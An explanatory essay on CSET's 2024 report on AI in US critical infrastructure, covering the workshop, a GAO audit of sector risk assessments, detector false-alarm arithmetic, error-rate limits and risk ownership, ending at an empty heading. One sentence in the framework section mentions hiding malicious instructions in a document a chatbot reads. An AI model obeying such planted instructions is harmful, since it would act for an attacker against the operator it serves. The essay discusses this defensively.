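# Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI: the 2024 CSET workshop report

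## The June 2024 workshop and the evidence behind the report

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, by Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), is a policy report on how American banks, power companies, water utilities and similar organisations should manage artificial intelligence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in October 2024 after hosting a workshop on the subject that June. The report mainly recommends more caution with generative AI than with older kinds of AI. Operators have used the older kinds for years, with good results in cyber defence, and even small operators have strong reasons to adopt them. Generative AI is newer and harder to predict, so operators should find out whether they are ready for it before they trust it with sensitive or critical work. Much of the rest of the report concerns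 obstacles: small operators lack money and staff, companies have not settled who is responsible for AI risk, and official guidance overlaps.

A 2001 US statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A city's drinking-water supply is one example. Federal policy sorts these systems into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead agency, called a sector risk management agency (SRMA). The Environmental Protection Agency is the SRMA for water. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates work across sectors and gives operators some direct help, such as free cybersecurity services. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, so federal programmes often depend on companies choosing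 to take part, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

Information technology (IT) handles an organisation's data and includes systems such as a water utility's email and billing. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the pumps at the utility's treatment plant. Operators typically put firewalls between the two, so an intruder who gets into the email cannot easily reach the pumps.

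Predictive AI, which the authors also call traditional AI, classifies things or makes forecasts from patterns in data. Banks use it to flag suspicious card payments. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or computer code. Customer-service chatbots use it, and so do security teams that search source code for flaws, an example from *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some generative models also power AI agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

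### The executive order behind the workshop

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.3 gave the sector agencies 90 days to send DHS an assessment of AI risks in their sectors, and required new assessments at least annually after that (Federal Register, 2023). The agencies had to consider how deploying AI might expose infrastructure to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and how to reduce those vulnerabilities.

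After the assessments, DHS was to write safety and security guidelines for operators within 180 days of the signing. Once it finished, the White House had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making some or all of those guidelines mandatory. Weak assessments could therefore have become the basis for binding rules.

The agencies met their January 2024 deadline, and DHS issued its guidelines that April, drawing on CISA's analysis of the agencies' submissions. When CSET held its workshop in June, operators had the new guidelines but, according to participants, were struggling to put such guidance into practice.

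### Who took part and how the authors worked

The workshop was a single in-person meeting of people from the federal government, think tanks, universities and industry, with five infrastructure sectors represented: communications, information technology, water, energy and financial services. They discussed attackers' use of AI against operators and weaknesses in operators' own AI systems. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), one panel covered the challenges of implementing and securing AI systems, and another covered a toolkit of technical and policy measures. Marisa Decillis, a PNNL adviser who sat on the first panel, was struck by how hard it is for small organisations to protect AI systems. She said a large electric company can hire specialists, while a small rural one may have to retrain its existing IT staff.

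Fifteen people wrote the report. Five worked at CSET, including the workshop's four organisers. Two came from PNNL, and five from companies or a trade association: PNC Financial Services, Microsoft, Ericsson, the security firm Andesite, and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities. The remaining three listed no affiliation. Microsoft also paid for the workshop and the report. The authors state that the views are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of Microsoft or the government.

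The report received funding from a company that sells AI to infrastructure operators and so has an interest in its recommendations. The company's influence is hard to see in the result, though. The report advises operators to be careful with generative AI and asks AI developers to disclose more about training data, test results and vulnerabilities, neither of which would obviously help sell AI. The mix of authors may matter more than the funding. Large firms and national bodies are well represented among their listed employers, but no author lists a water utility, although the report repeatedly discusses the troubles of small water providers.

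To pick their themes, the authors looked for topics that people from different sectors or agencies raised at several points in the conversation. Four stood out:

- the gap between large and small operators
- the blurred line between AI problems and cybersecurity problems
- unclear ownership of AI risk inside organisations
- fractured regulation and guidance

Crichton and colleagues treat the repetition as a sign that these topics mattered to the participants, which is a fair reading. If a banker, a utility representative and a federal official all raise the same problem unprompted, it is probably not specific to one company.

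The workshop cannot show how common a problem is. The report does not include a headcount or a tally of who raised which concern, and its authors did not survey operators. Its statement that small providers struggle to attract AI staff rests on informed testimony, which cannot establish whether the problem affects a third of water utilities or nearly all of them. Only five of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors were represented. The other 11 include health care, transportation, dams, chemicals, and food and agriculture, so the workshop cannot show whether a hospital's worries about AI resemble a bank's.

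### What CSET found about AI in use

Before the workshop, CSET's researchers tried to find out what AI the operators of critical infrastructure were using. They covered three of the five sectors, finance, energy and water, and started with federal agency reports. The Treasury and the Department of Energy had published fairly comprehensive reports, but the Environmental Protection Agency's material on water was old and limited, so the researchers turned to literature reviews in two water-science journals. For finance and energy, they added a journal article and a consultancy's brief, among other sources. Some of this research dealt with infrastructure outside the United States. The agencies' own AI inventories were of little use because they list an agency's internal uses of AI and leave out those of the sector it oversees.

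CSET sorted the uses into three categories. IT uses are the ones sectors share most, since every sector has networks to defend. The use of AI to scan security logs for anomalies dates back to the 1990s, and its use to detect malicious events has developed over the past 20 years. Generative AI has added possible uses such as fixing vulnerable code and analysing how attackers behave. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites the CSET report for this history and for the distinction between AI safety and AI security. The paper argues that the government should designate AI itself as a critical infrastructure sector, which CSET did not propose.

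Sector-specific uses, such as forecasting power demand or detecting fraud, overlap little between sectors, which makes it harder to apply a common approach to managing their risks.

In OT, the third category, CSET found some traditional AI, for instance in tools that give staff a clearer picture of how a system is running, but no explicit example of generative AI. CSET attributes the slow uptake partly to fear of causing errors in critical equipment, and notes that the energy sector was already considering using AI for real-time control of its infrastructure, with humans in the loop.

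The review supports the claim that nobody had explicitly reported generative AI in OT in three sectors by mid-2024. It does not show that nobody was using it, because many of the sources did not identify the kind of model they described. The Department of Energy's summary, for example, discussed AI-directed and AI-assisted control of energy systems without specifying whether the models were generative or traditional, so some could have been generative. The finding is also not a guide to practice in late 2026.

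The report's only figure shows all the AI uses that CSET found. It divides each of the three sectors into IT, OT and sector-specific uses, and each of those into current or near-term and long-term uses, which makes 18 boxes. According to a footnote, CSET found no examples in its sources for five of them. Finance has no OT examples in either period, water has no current or near-term examples in IT or OT, and energy has no long-term examples in IT.

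Banks run little industrial equipment, so the figure's empty box for financial OT is unsurprising. The empty box for water IT is odder, since the authors write elsewhere that AI often detects malicious activity in IT, including at water facilities. Power companies will presumably keep finding new uses for AI on their office networks, so the blank there is also hard to believe. The blanks mostly reflect thin literature, so the figure is not a reliable guide to where AI has been adopted.

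Even for the filled boxes, the researchers often could not tell whether an operator had deployed a system, was considering it, or had only read about the idea. Many of the published uses were theoretical or had been tried only in a laboratory or another controlled setting. For example, the developers of an irrigation system meant to save water on farms built a prototype with data from real environments but never tested it in the field. CSET also could not establish how many of the thousands of organisations in these sectors use AI.

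This experience led Crichton and colleagues to urge the government to expand its monitoring of AI across the sectors and to collect two details that the existing sources kept leaving out: whether the organisation uses the system experimentally or in live operation, and what type of model it is. Both affect the risk. A forecasting model on a researcher's laptop and a language model connected to a substation might each appear in an inventory as "AI for grid management", but only the second could cause a power cut. The authors suggest collecting the details through efforts such as CISA's annual cross-sector risk assessments.

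### The audit and the end of the assessments

Two months after the report came out, federal auditors at GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of all 17 risk assessments that the order had called for. They checked each assessment, one for each sector and one for the elections subsector, against six activities drawn from federal guidance on assessing risk. GAO did not say which sectors had which results because the assessments may contain sensitive information.

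| Activity | Assessments that fully met it (of 17) | Where the others fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two did so in part |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 did so in part, one not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured likelihood together with impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One gave none |
| Match those measures to specific risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

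The fourth row, on the level of risk, matters most. GAO defines the level of risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do, and an agency needs both to set priorities. Suppose a water utility's chatbot often misquotes bills, while its pump-control software has a small chance of contaminating the supply. An agency that knows only that both could go wrong cannot tell which to address first. Most of the assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, but only one gave any likelihood. This also affected the last row, because agencies that had not evaluated the level of risk were poorly placed to match remedies to risks.

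Some of the agencies' excuses for these omissions were good. They had only ninety days, and CISA officials pointed out that the technology was changing quickly and that there was little historical data on its use in the sectors, which makes it hard to estimate the probability of a failure reliably. But GAO also traced the omissions to DHS's guidance and template, which most of the agencies had followed. These did not ask for likelihood, for the level of risk, or for a match between remedies and risks. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, with room for percentages or rankings, but it still did not fully cover likelihood.

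All 17 assessments passed the audit's criterion on uses of AI, but the criterion was generous. An assessment met it by identifying "potential or actual uses", so a list that mixed working systems with distant possibilities could get full marks. The same mixture had frustrated CSET's researchers, so the audit's result does not contradict them.

GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly update its guidance and template to close the gaps, and share the updated versions with every sector agency. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. It also expected the agencies to finish their second round of assessments by the end of January 2025.

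On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which ended the yearly requirement. The order is one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In March 2025, Executive Order 14239 required the national security adviser to review critical infrastructure policy within 180 days, or by about September 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents due under that order were still not available.

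DHS has told GAO that nobody can develop sector risk assessments, on AI or any other subject, until the review of the government's main infrastructure security memorandum, issued in April 2024, is complete. CISA says it will return to the issue with the sector agencies once it receives instructions. Until then, the method CSET suggested for collecting better information on AI use is unavailable. GAO's recommendation remained open as of July 2026, and DHS has moved its estimated completion date from 31 March 2025 to 31 March 2027.

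## Deciding whether to put an AI system into service

An operator considering an AI system has about seven things to do. Crichton and colleagues mention all of them but do not present them as a procedure, so the order in the table is only for ease of explanation.

| Step | What the 2024 report contains |
|---|---|
| Name the use and the type of AI | A request that government monitors record both |
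| Weigh the benefit | A list of benefits, with no method for weighing them |
| List the risks | A discussion of attackers' AI and the operator's own |
| Check readiness | A recommendation to operators |
| Get information from the developer | A recommendation that developers publish it |
| Test the system | A recommendation that government support test facilities |
| Deploy or decline | Advice to be cautious with newer AI, but no rule for deciding |

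*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* gives a position to one step, the readiness check, which it calls "a critical first step". The check comes fourth here because an operator's readiness depends on the system it plans to use. A utility may be ready for a spam filter but far from ready for software that adjusts chlorine levels.

### Naming the use and weighing the benefit

The type of AI matters as much when buying a system as when compiling a government inventory. For example, "AI for pump maintenance" could describe a forecasting model, which might lead to a crew going out too early, or a chatbot for technicians, which might give a false pressure setting.

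Workshop participants generally agreed that AI has many benefits for infrastructure. The best established come from predictive AI. Participants also saw uses for AI in helping first responders set priorities, searching networks for intruders and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. The report does not quantify these benefits.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other government agencies, gives the example of a fictional organisation that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The organisation sets targets in advance of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. Such targets give an operator a reason to stop if a trial falls short. CISA also tells operators to check whether an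 established tool would meet the need before they try something more complex.

### Attackers' AI and the operator's own AI

Crichton and colleagues divide AI risk into two types, attackers using AI against infrastructure and weaknesses or failures in the AI that operators install. An operator that decides not to install an AI system avoids only the second type and is still exposed to attackers who use AI.

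Workshop participants worried that AI would help intruders find ways in, map complicated networks and avoid detection, and that cheap tools would let less skilled people attempt attacks. Language models were already making phishing emails more convincing. But *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* says that adding AI "does not necessarily present a novel threat", because capable attackers were already targeting infrastructure. It also says that attackers might soon use AI agents.

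CISA reported at the end of November, in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), that it had responded to many American incidents in which attackers used agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The targets included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. In August, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) had warned that attackers were using AI-generated tools against American industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves, in sectors including energy, water and food production. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, that activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

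The 2024 report's view of attack techniques is still accurate. CISA says AI agents let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but don't change their methods or the weaknesses they target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar forecast in 2025, saying that by 2027 AI tools would increase the volume of attacks on systems that lack security updates.

For a small utility, though, the number of attacks may matter more than how new they are. A town waterworks could once hope that skilled attackers would choose other targets, but that hope weakens as attacks take less effort. It is hard to tell how far it has weakened, because CISA's alert doesn't give a count of incidents, and *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reported that a spokesperson would not give the number of federal agencies affected.

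The operator's own AI brings different problems, starting with data leakage. An AI company may store the operator's data on its servers, or an employee may paste sensitive information into an outside chatbot. Even before adopting a system, an operator may have to map its networks to find out whether the system would be useful, and that map would be valuable to attackers.

A new system also gives intruders another thing to attack. The danger grows if the system spans the firewalls between IT and OT.

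AI systems can also fail without an attacker. Nobody can test every input a generative system might receive, so it may fail in ways its developer never saw. A predictive model that reads a dozen sensors faces a narrower range of inputs, but it can still become less accurate when the plant changes and the readings no longer resemble its training data.

Finally, staff may be unable to trace how a system reached its output. If a model recommends closing a valve and nobody can find out why, the engineer on duty must trust the recommendation or redo the analysis. Crichton and colleagues add that few people at infrastructure operators or AI companies understand both AI and infrastructure.

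### Barriers in plants that cannot stop

Some obstacles are specific to infrastructure. Energy, water and communications operators can take systems offline only in limited windows, which makes even installing an AI system difficult. Much of their equipment is old and produces no usable digital output for a model to learn from, such as dials that someone reads by eye. Small utilities also tend to configure machines for their own needs, so a model trained on a pump in one town may not work on the same type of pump in another.

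Testing is the hardest of these problems. If an AI system will control physical equipment, testing it thoroughly may be too expensive or technically impossible. For example, a water utility would not deliberately overpressure a main to see how the software responds.

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* compares the arrival of AI with the earlier spread of remote connections, which let operators monitor and run equipment from a distance but also gave attackers new ways in. The comparison still holds, partly because remote connections are still a security problem. In October 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) described recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Much of the affected technology should not have been on the internet, and it had default passwords or none.

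An operator should ask what a new AI system connects to before considering what it can do. However, comparing an AI system to a remote connection covers only security. A remote connection is dangerous mainly because someone may misuse it, whereas an AI system can give a wrong answer without any intruder.

### Caution with generative AI, urgency in cyber defence

Crichton and colleagues advise operators to be cautious with newer AI and point them to tools for judging their own readiness, such as the AI Maturity Model from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The report does not suggest a minimum level of maturity, so each operator must decide what level is enough.

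Yet *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* also warns that smaller providers "can ill afford to be left behind" in using AI for cyber defence, since AI may make attacks faster and harder to notice. The manager of a small utility could reasonably be unsure whether to wait or adopt AI quickly.

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* treats adoption as urgent for anomaly and threat detection, which relies on older, mature machine learning, but advises caution with newer tools. For small operators, it favours detection sold as a service, or products that a supplier adapts to the operator's unusual equipment.

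A mature detector is not necessarily useful. Suppose a small water utility logs 100,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Staff need five minutes to check each alert.

| | 0.5% false alarm rate | 0.01% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 9 | 9 |
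| False alerts a day | about 500 | about 10 |
| Total alerts a day | about 509 | about 19 |
| Staff time a day | about 42 hours | about 95 minutes |

At the higher rate, the utility would need more than five people working eight-hour days just to check alerts, fewer than 2% of which would be real. At the lower rate, nearly half would be real, and one employee could check them all in a morning. Both versions miss one malicious event a day.

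The base rate of malicious events is so low here that even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more false alerts than real ones. The supplier could truthfully advertise the worse detector as 99.5% accurate, although a detector that never raised an alert would be more accurate still, at 99.99%.

The utility should therefore ask for the false alarm rate and run a trial on its own logs. One day of logs would be enough to distinguish a detector that raises 10 false alerts a day from one that raises 500. The trial would be much less useful for estimating how many attacks the detector catches, because the day contains only ten malicious events and the utility does not know which they are.

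Buying a service helps only if the supplier's staff check the alerts. If they merely forward the alerts, the utility still has the same 42 hours of work. Outsourcing also means sending logs to another company, which is one of the leakage risks that worried workshop participants. Outsourcing may still be worthwhile for a small utility, but the contract should specify who can see the logs and how long the supplier keeps them.

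By late 2026 the division between mature detection and newer tools had become harder to apply. *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, reports that in August more than 100 technology, security and financial firms urged governments, AI companies and security vendors to give infrastructure operators wider access to defensive AI models. Waiting is riskier when attackers already have AI agents. But experts at IANS say the difficulty is turning AI capabilities into operational readiness, which is close to what CSET said in 2024.

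A system's permissions are now a better guide to its risk than its age is. A language model that summarises alerts for an employee does limited harm when it errs, provided the employee checks the original logs. A predictive model that can shut down a pump could do far more harm, even if the technique is mature.

The warning about being left behind also needs qualifying, because several of the urgent defences in CISA's November alert don't require AI. These include connecting fewer devices to the internet, installing security updates promptly, strengthening logins and separating networks. A utility whose pumps can be reached from the open internet with a default password should fix that before looking for an AI-based detector.

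### What to ask the developer

Many operators lack the expertise to judge an AI product, so Crichton and colleagues want developers to publish more about their models. One way to do this is a model card, a short document that describes a model, its intended uses and how it performed in tests. They also want developers to disclose where the training data came from, evaluation results and known vulnerabilities. For the invented water utility, the most useful information would be the false alarm rate and a description of the network on which the developer measured it.

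*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* also asks developers to work on interpretability and explainability. Interpretability is the ability to analyse the inner workings that produce a model's decision. Explainability means giving reasons for the model's behaviour afterwards, and these can sound plausible without matching what happened inside the model. According to the report, interpretability may be especially important for logging and verification, while a lack of explainability deters operators from using AI in OT or with customers. Workshop participants acknowledged that no complete solution existed. In late 2025 CISA still considered it an open question whether interpretability and explainability tools would be adequate for OT.

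These are requests, and a developer can ignore them. CISA suggests that operators put similar demands into their contracts with OT suppliers:

- details of the AI features in a product and where the models run
- notice if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice
- limits on training AI with the operator's data
- the option to run without constant internet access
- control over when to switch AI features off

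This advice is practical for a large power company, but a water utility with a few thousand customers has little bargaining power and may have to accept the standard contract or go without the system.

### Testing and the fate of the AI Safety Institute

Crichton and colleagues describe the evaluation of AI models as immature. Developers conduct many of the tests themselves, and nobody has a way to check the results independently. They ask government to support test beds, facilities where researchers can try AI on realistic infrastructure without endangering real systems. They also suggest outside audits against agreed benchmarks. They thought the AI Safety Institute could play a leading role if it got more money and staff. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

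The Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By November 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the Associated Press found that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

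The centre still makes some public announcements. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from later in November, says that the centre wants public comment on a draft document about evaluation. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" means the extra ability a system gives its user.) But a small centre without a permanent leader is not the well-funded evaluator that CSET had in mind, and its informal link to the White House makes it harder to present as independent.

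Other parts of NIST have moved closer to the recommendation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), published in July, describes a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers cannot train their models on the answers if they have not seen the data. NIST is also carrying out two efforts for the Genesis Mission, a national AI programme, through its Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure (NIST, 2026). Neither project is a test bed open to all infrastructure sectors, as CSET proposed.

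Operators will still have to do some testing themselves, because a national grade cannot measure how a model handles one utility's pumps. CISA recommends working in stages. The operator starts on infrastructure built for testing, where rough simulations allow quick trials, then moves to realistic systems with actual hardware attached, and finally tries the AI in live operation. Software versions of industrial controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects do not matter. These methods reduce the testing problem, but simulations still leave out anything their designers did not think to include.

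### Putting AI near physical equipment

CSET's 2024 sources contained no explicit example of generative AI in OT, and its report has little specific advice on the subject. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners fills much of that gap with four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training staff will need.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain, starting with whether the operator has a good case for it.
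3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks, including continued testing.
4. Embed safety and security practices into AI and the OT systems that use it.

CISA is stricter than CSET about language models. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because they can hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Typically, predictive models are used nearer the machinery, for instance to look for early signs of equipment trouble, while language models belong on the business network, where they can analyse data exported from the plant.

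The recommended design limits the damage from a bad output or a break-in. The plant sends data to the AI, which has no standing connection back into the plant. A person stays involved in decisions about critical equipment. If the AI fails, the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

Operators may not be able to rely on manual control for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, which could make manual control even harder to sustain.

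The survey figure appears in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group. The coalition drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the security community. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defence in OT, and resilience during disruption. Like CSET, the coalition is interested in AI for defence, but it also wants to use it in OT, where CSET found operators hesitant. The coalition's members include companies that sell OT security products, so its enthusiasm for new defences is unsurprising. Its emphasis on resilience is harder to explain by self-interest, because keeping a plant running by hand depends largely on trained staff and practice.

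John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's advice was excellent but 15 or 20 years late. He said operators cannot easily replace many old systems and cannot even isolate some of them from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. The same objection applies to the joint guidance, which assumes that an operator can separate its networks and fall back on manual control. An operator that can do neither should decline any AI that acts on its equipment, but it could still use a detector that only reads copies of the plant's data.

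## Assigning responsibility for AI risk and choosing which guidance to follow

At many operators, nobody is clearly responsible for deciding whether an AI system goes into service and answering for it afterwards. One workshop participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that top executives toss to one another.

Responsibility for AI risk is hard to assign because AI cuts across the roles of the heads of technology, security and data. Suppose a water company's engineers buy a leak detector that runs on the IT department's servers and learns from customers' meter readings. If it starts missing leaks, each of the three can plausibly blame something outside their own department. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide, calls for clear and documented responsibilities, but Crichton and colleagues point out that it gives little detail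 on who should hold them.

### Who should own AI risk

Crichton and colleagues describe some arrangements already in use and suggest others. They say little about the merits of each, but the trade-offs are fairly clear.

| Owner of AI risk | In its favour | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A new chief AI officer | One person has the time and expertise to follow every system | The post is expensive, and someone hired to expand AI may be slow to stop it |
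| A chief resilience officer | Already plans for failures and outages | May overlook harm that causes no outage, such as unfair decisions |
| An existing officer with a second role, typically the chief data officer | Cheap and quick to arrange | AI competes with the officer's main job, and the arrangement may lapse |
| A committee of executives | Brings together everyone whose work AI affects | Members may discuss a risk without anyone deciding |
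| A named board member at a local utility | Has authority over management | Probably lacks technical knowledge and is rarely on site |

Most organisations had split responsibility for AI risk among several roles or added it to an existing officer's job. The report suggests that large companies appoint a chief AI officer, or set up a committee if they do not want to create a post. For small operators, and for any operator that uses AI very narrowly, it suggests giving the responsibility to an existing officer instead or, at a local provider, to a specific board member.

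That preference is sensible, since a utility with a dozen employees cannot justify a chief AI officer. But a board member who attends a monthly meeting cannot switch off a faulty system at night, so the utility also needs to name an employee, whatever their title, with the power to refuse a system or stop it.

Newer federal guidance supports the report's advice to manage AI within an organisation's existing risk processes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks also need not set a separate "risk appetite" (the amount of risk they are willing to accept) for AI. They should instead record how AI adds to risks they already manage, such as bad loans or failed payments.

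*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, takes a similar approach for organisations of all sizes. Each part of an organisation lists its technology risks in a register, and senior managers combine the registers to see the risks across the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), expressing these risks in common terms, such as money or damage to the mission, lets executives compare them with other risks. The water company could then compare the risk from its leak detector with the risk from an ageing pump when it plans its budget.

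### Setting an acceptable error rate

Many infrastructure operators have a "compliance culture" because they provide essential services under heavy regulation. Their rules tend to be binary, so an operator either meets a requirement or does not. But an AI model's output is probabilistic, and an operator cannot guarantee that it will always be right. Crichton and colleagues therefore call for a "risk-aware culture", in which staff work to make harm less likely instead of completing a checklist.

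They do not explain how an operator would decide how much error to accept. Suppose a gas company wants a language model to sort online messages from customers and send any report of a gas smell to its emergency team. The company receives 2,000 such reports a year. It could set a limit as follows:

1. **Choose a tolerable outcome.** After looking at how often its staff overlook reports, the company decides to accept one overlooked report every five years.
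2. **Turn it into a rate.** Five years bring 10,000 reports, so the limit is 1 in 10,000.
3. **Allow for a backup.** If a keyword filter catches nine out of ten reports that the model overlooks, the model itself may overlook 1 in 1,000.
4. **Test the model.** A model that overlooks 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of handling n reports without a miss. That chance falls to about 5% at 3,000 reports. If the model handles 3,000 past reports without a miss, the company can be reasonably confident that it is within the limit.

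The company would need 18 months of past reports for this test, compared with 15 years' worth (about 30,000 reports) without the filter. But it would also need separate evidence for the nine-in-ten figure, because a misspelt message that fools the model may also fool the filter. It would need a separate limit for false alarms too, since they can overwhelm staff, as in the earlier water utility example.

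A regulator would need to see why the company chose its limit, how closely the test messages resembled live ones, and what evidence supports the filter. The regulator would also need records of the model's performance in service and a plan in case the model exceeds the limit.

All of this is compatible with a binary rule. A regulator can require a 1-in-1,000 limit and a test of 3,000 reports, and the company either passes or fails. The clash between compliance and probability is therefore less fundamental than the report suggests. The harder problem is that a pass may not last as customers' messages and models change. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continually monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

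Few systems justify this much work. The OCC suggests stricter controls for systems whose failure could have more serious consequences, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

There is still a good case for firm requirements in essential services. Households usually cannot choose another water supplier, so they bear the consequences of whatever error rate the utility accepts. A company that sets its own limit may also convince itself that a convenient one is acceptable. Fixed rules are easier for a small operator to follow and for an inspector to check.

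Some safeguards need no statistics. For example, a relief valve can open at a set pressure whatever an AI system recommends. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST plan for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, lists fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output) among the sectors' stringent requirements. Operators can keep fixed limits around the equipment and use error rates to judge the AI within those limits.

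### Using the AI RMF with the Cybersecurity Framework

Crichton and colleagues recommend that operators base their AI risk management on the AI RMF. But many existing practices follow another voluntary NIST guide, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), and workshop participants struggled to use the two together.

Part of the trouble was the amount of guidance. Besides these two frameworks, operators faced NIST's Privacy Framework, a "playbook" for the AI RMF, the Federal Trade Commission's privacy principles and various international standards. Each recommends many practices. The combined list can burden even a well-resourced operator, and a utility with one IT employee could spend months working out where to start. Participants complained that nobody had told them which practices should come first when money is short.

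The frameworks also have different structures. The CSF has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The AI RMF has four: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. None of these four is equivalent to Protect, which covers safeguards. An operator can borrow safeguards from the CSF, but they may not cover weaknesses specific to AI. For example, a strong password keeps intruders out of a chatbot's server, but it doesn't stop someone from hiding malicious instructions in a document that the chatbot reads.

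NIST intended the frameworks to work together, which partly makes up for the missing function. The AI RMF refers readers to the CSF for managing cybersecurity risks. An operator that already uses the CSF could keep it as the base and add the AI RMF's questions about what an AI system is for, how often it errs and whom it could hurt. The operator would still have to work out which safeguards the system needs.

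### Why a credit score is hard to classify

Dividing the work between an AI team and a cybersecurity team is no easier. Crichton and colleagues give the example of bias in credit scoring, which they argue falls under both AI safety (harm from errors and bias) and AI security (attacks and misuse) because credit decisions are a critical function of the financial sector. That reason doesn't really explain what bias has to do with security.

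The report draws on *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which defines safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. A security failure can therefore cause a safety failure.

Suppose a bank's model starts rejecting too many applicants from one district. This could be a safety problem, if the model learned the pattern from old lending records, or a security problem, if someone tampered with its training data. Both would affect applicants the same way, and the bank may not know which has happened when the first complaints arrive. The bank should therefore decide in advance which team will investigate.

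The two fields also measure risk differently. Safety work often estimates how frequently something goes wrong in ordinary use. Security work looks for the worst an attacker could do, because an attacker might be able to reliably trigger a fault that happens by accident only once in a million times. For example, a fraudster who finds an odd combination of answers that earns a high credit score can use it on every application. Testing the model on thousands of honest applicants would probably never reveal the flaw. The gas company's 3,000 reports have the same limitation.

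Qi and colleagues want risk managers to consider both safety and security explicitly, because work on one can leave out the other. American makers of medical devices already had to follow a risk management framework for safety when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made considering cybersecurity a legal requirement in 2022. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) builds on this work and recommends a unified risk framework, with teams that include both safety engineers and cybersecurity experts. For the bank, that could mean one owner for the credit model but separate tests for accidental bias and deliberate manipulation.

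### What became of the requests for tailored guidance

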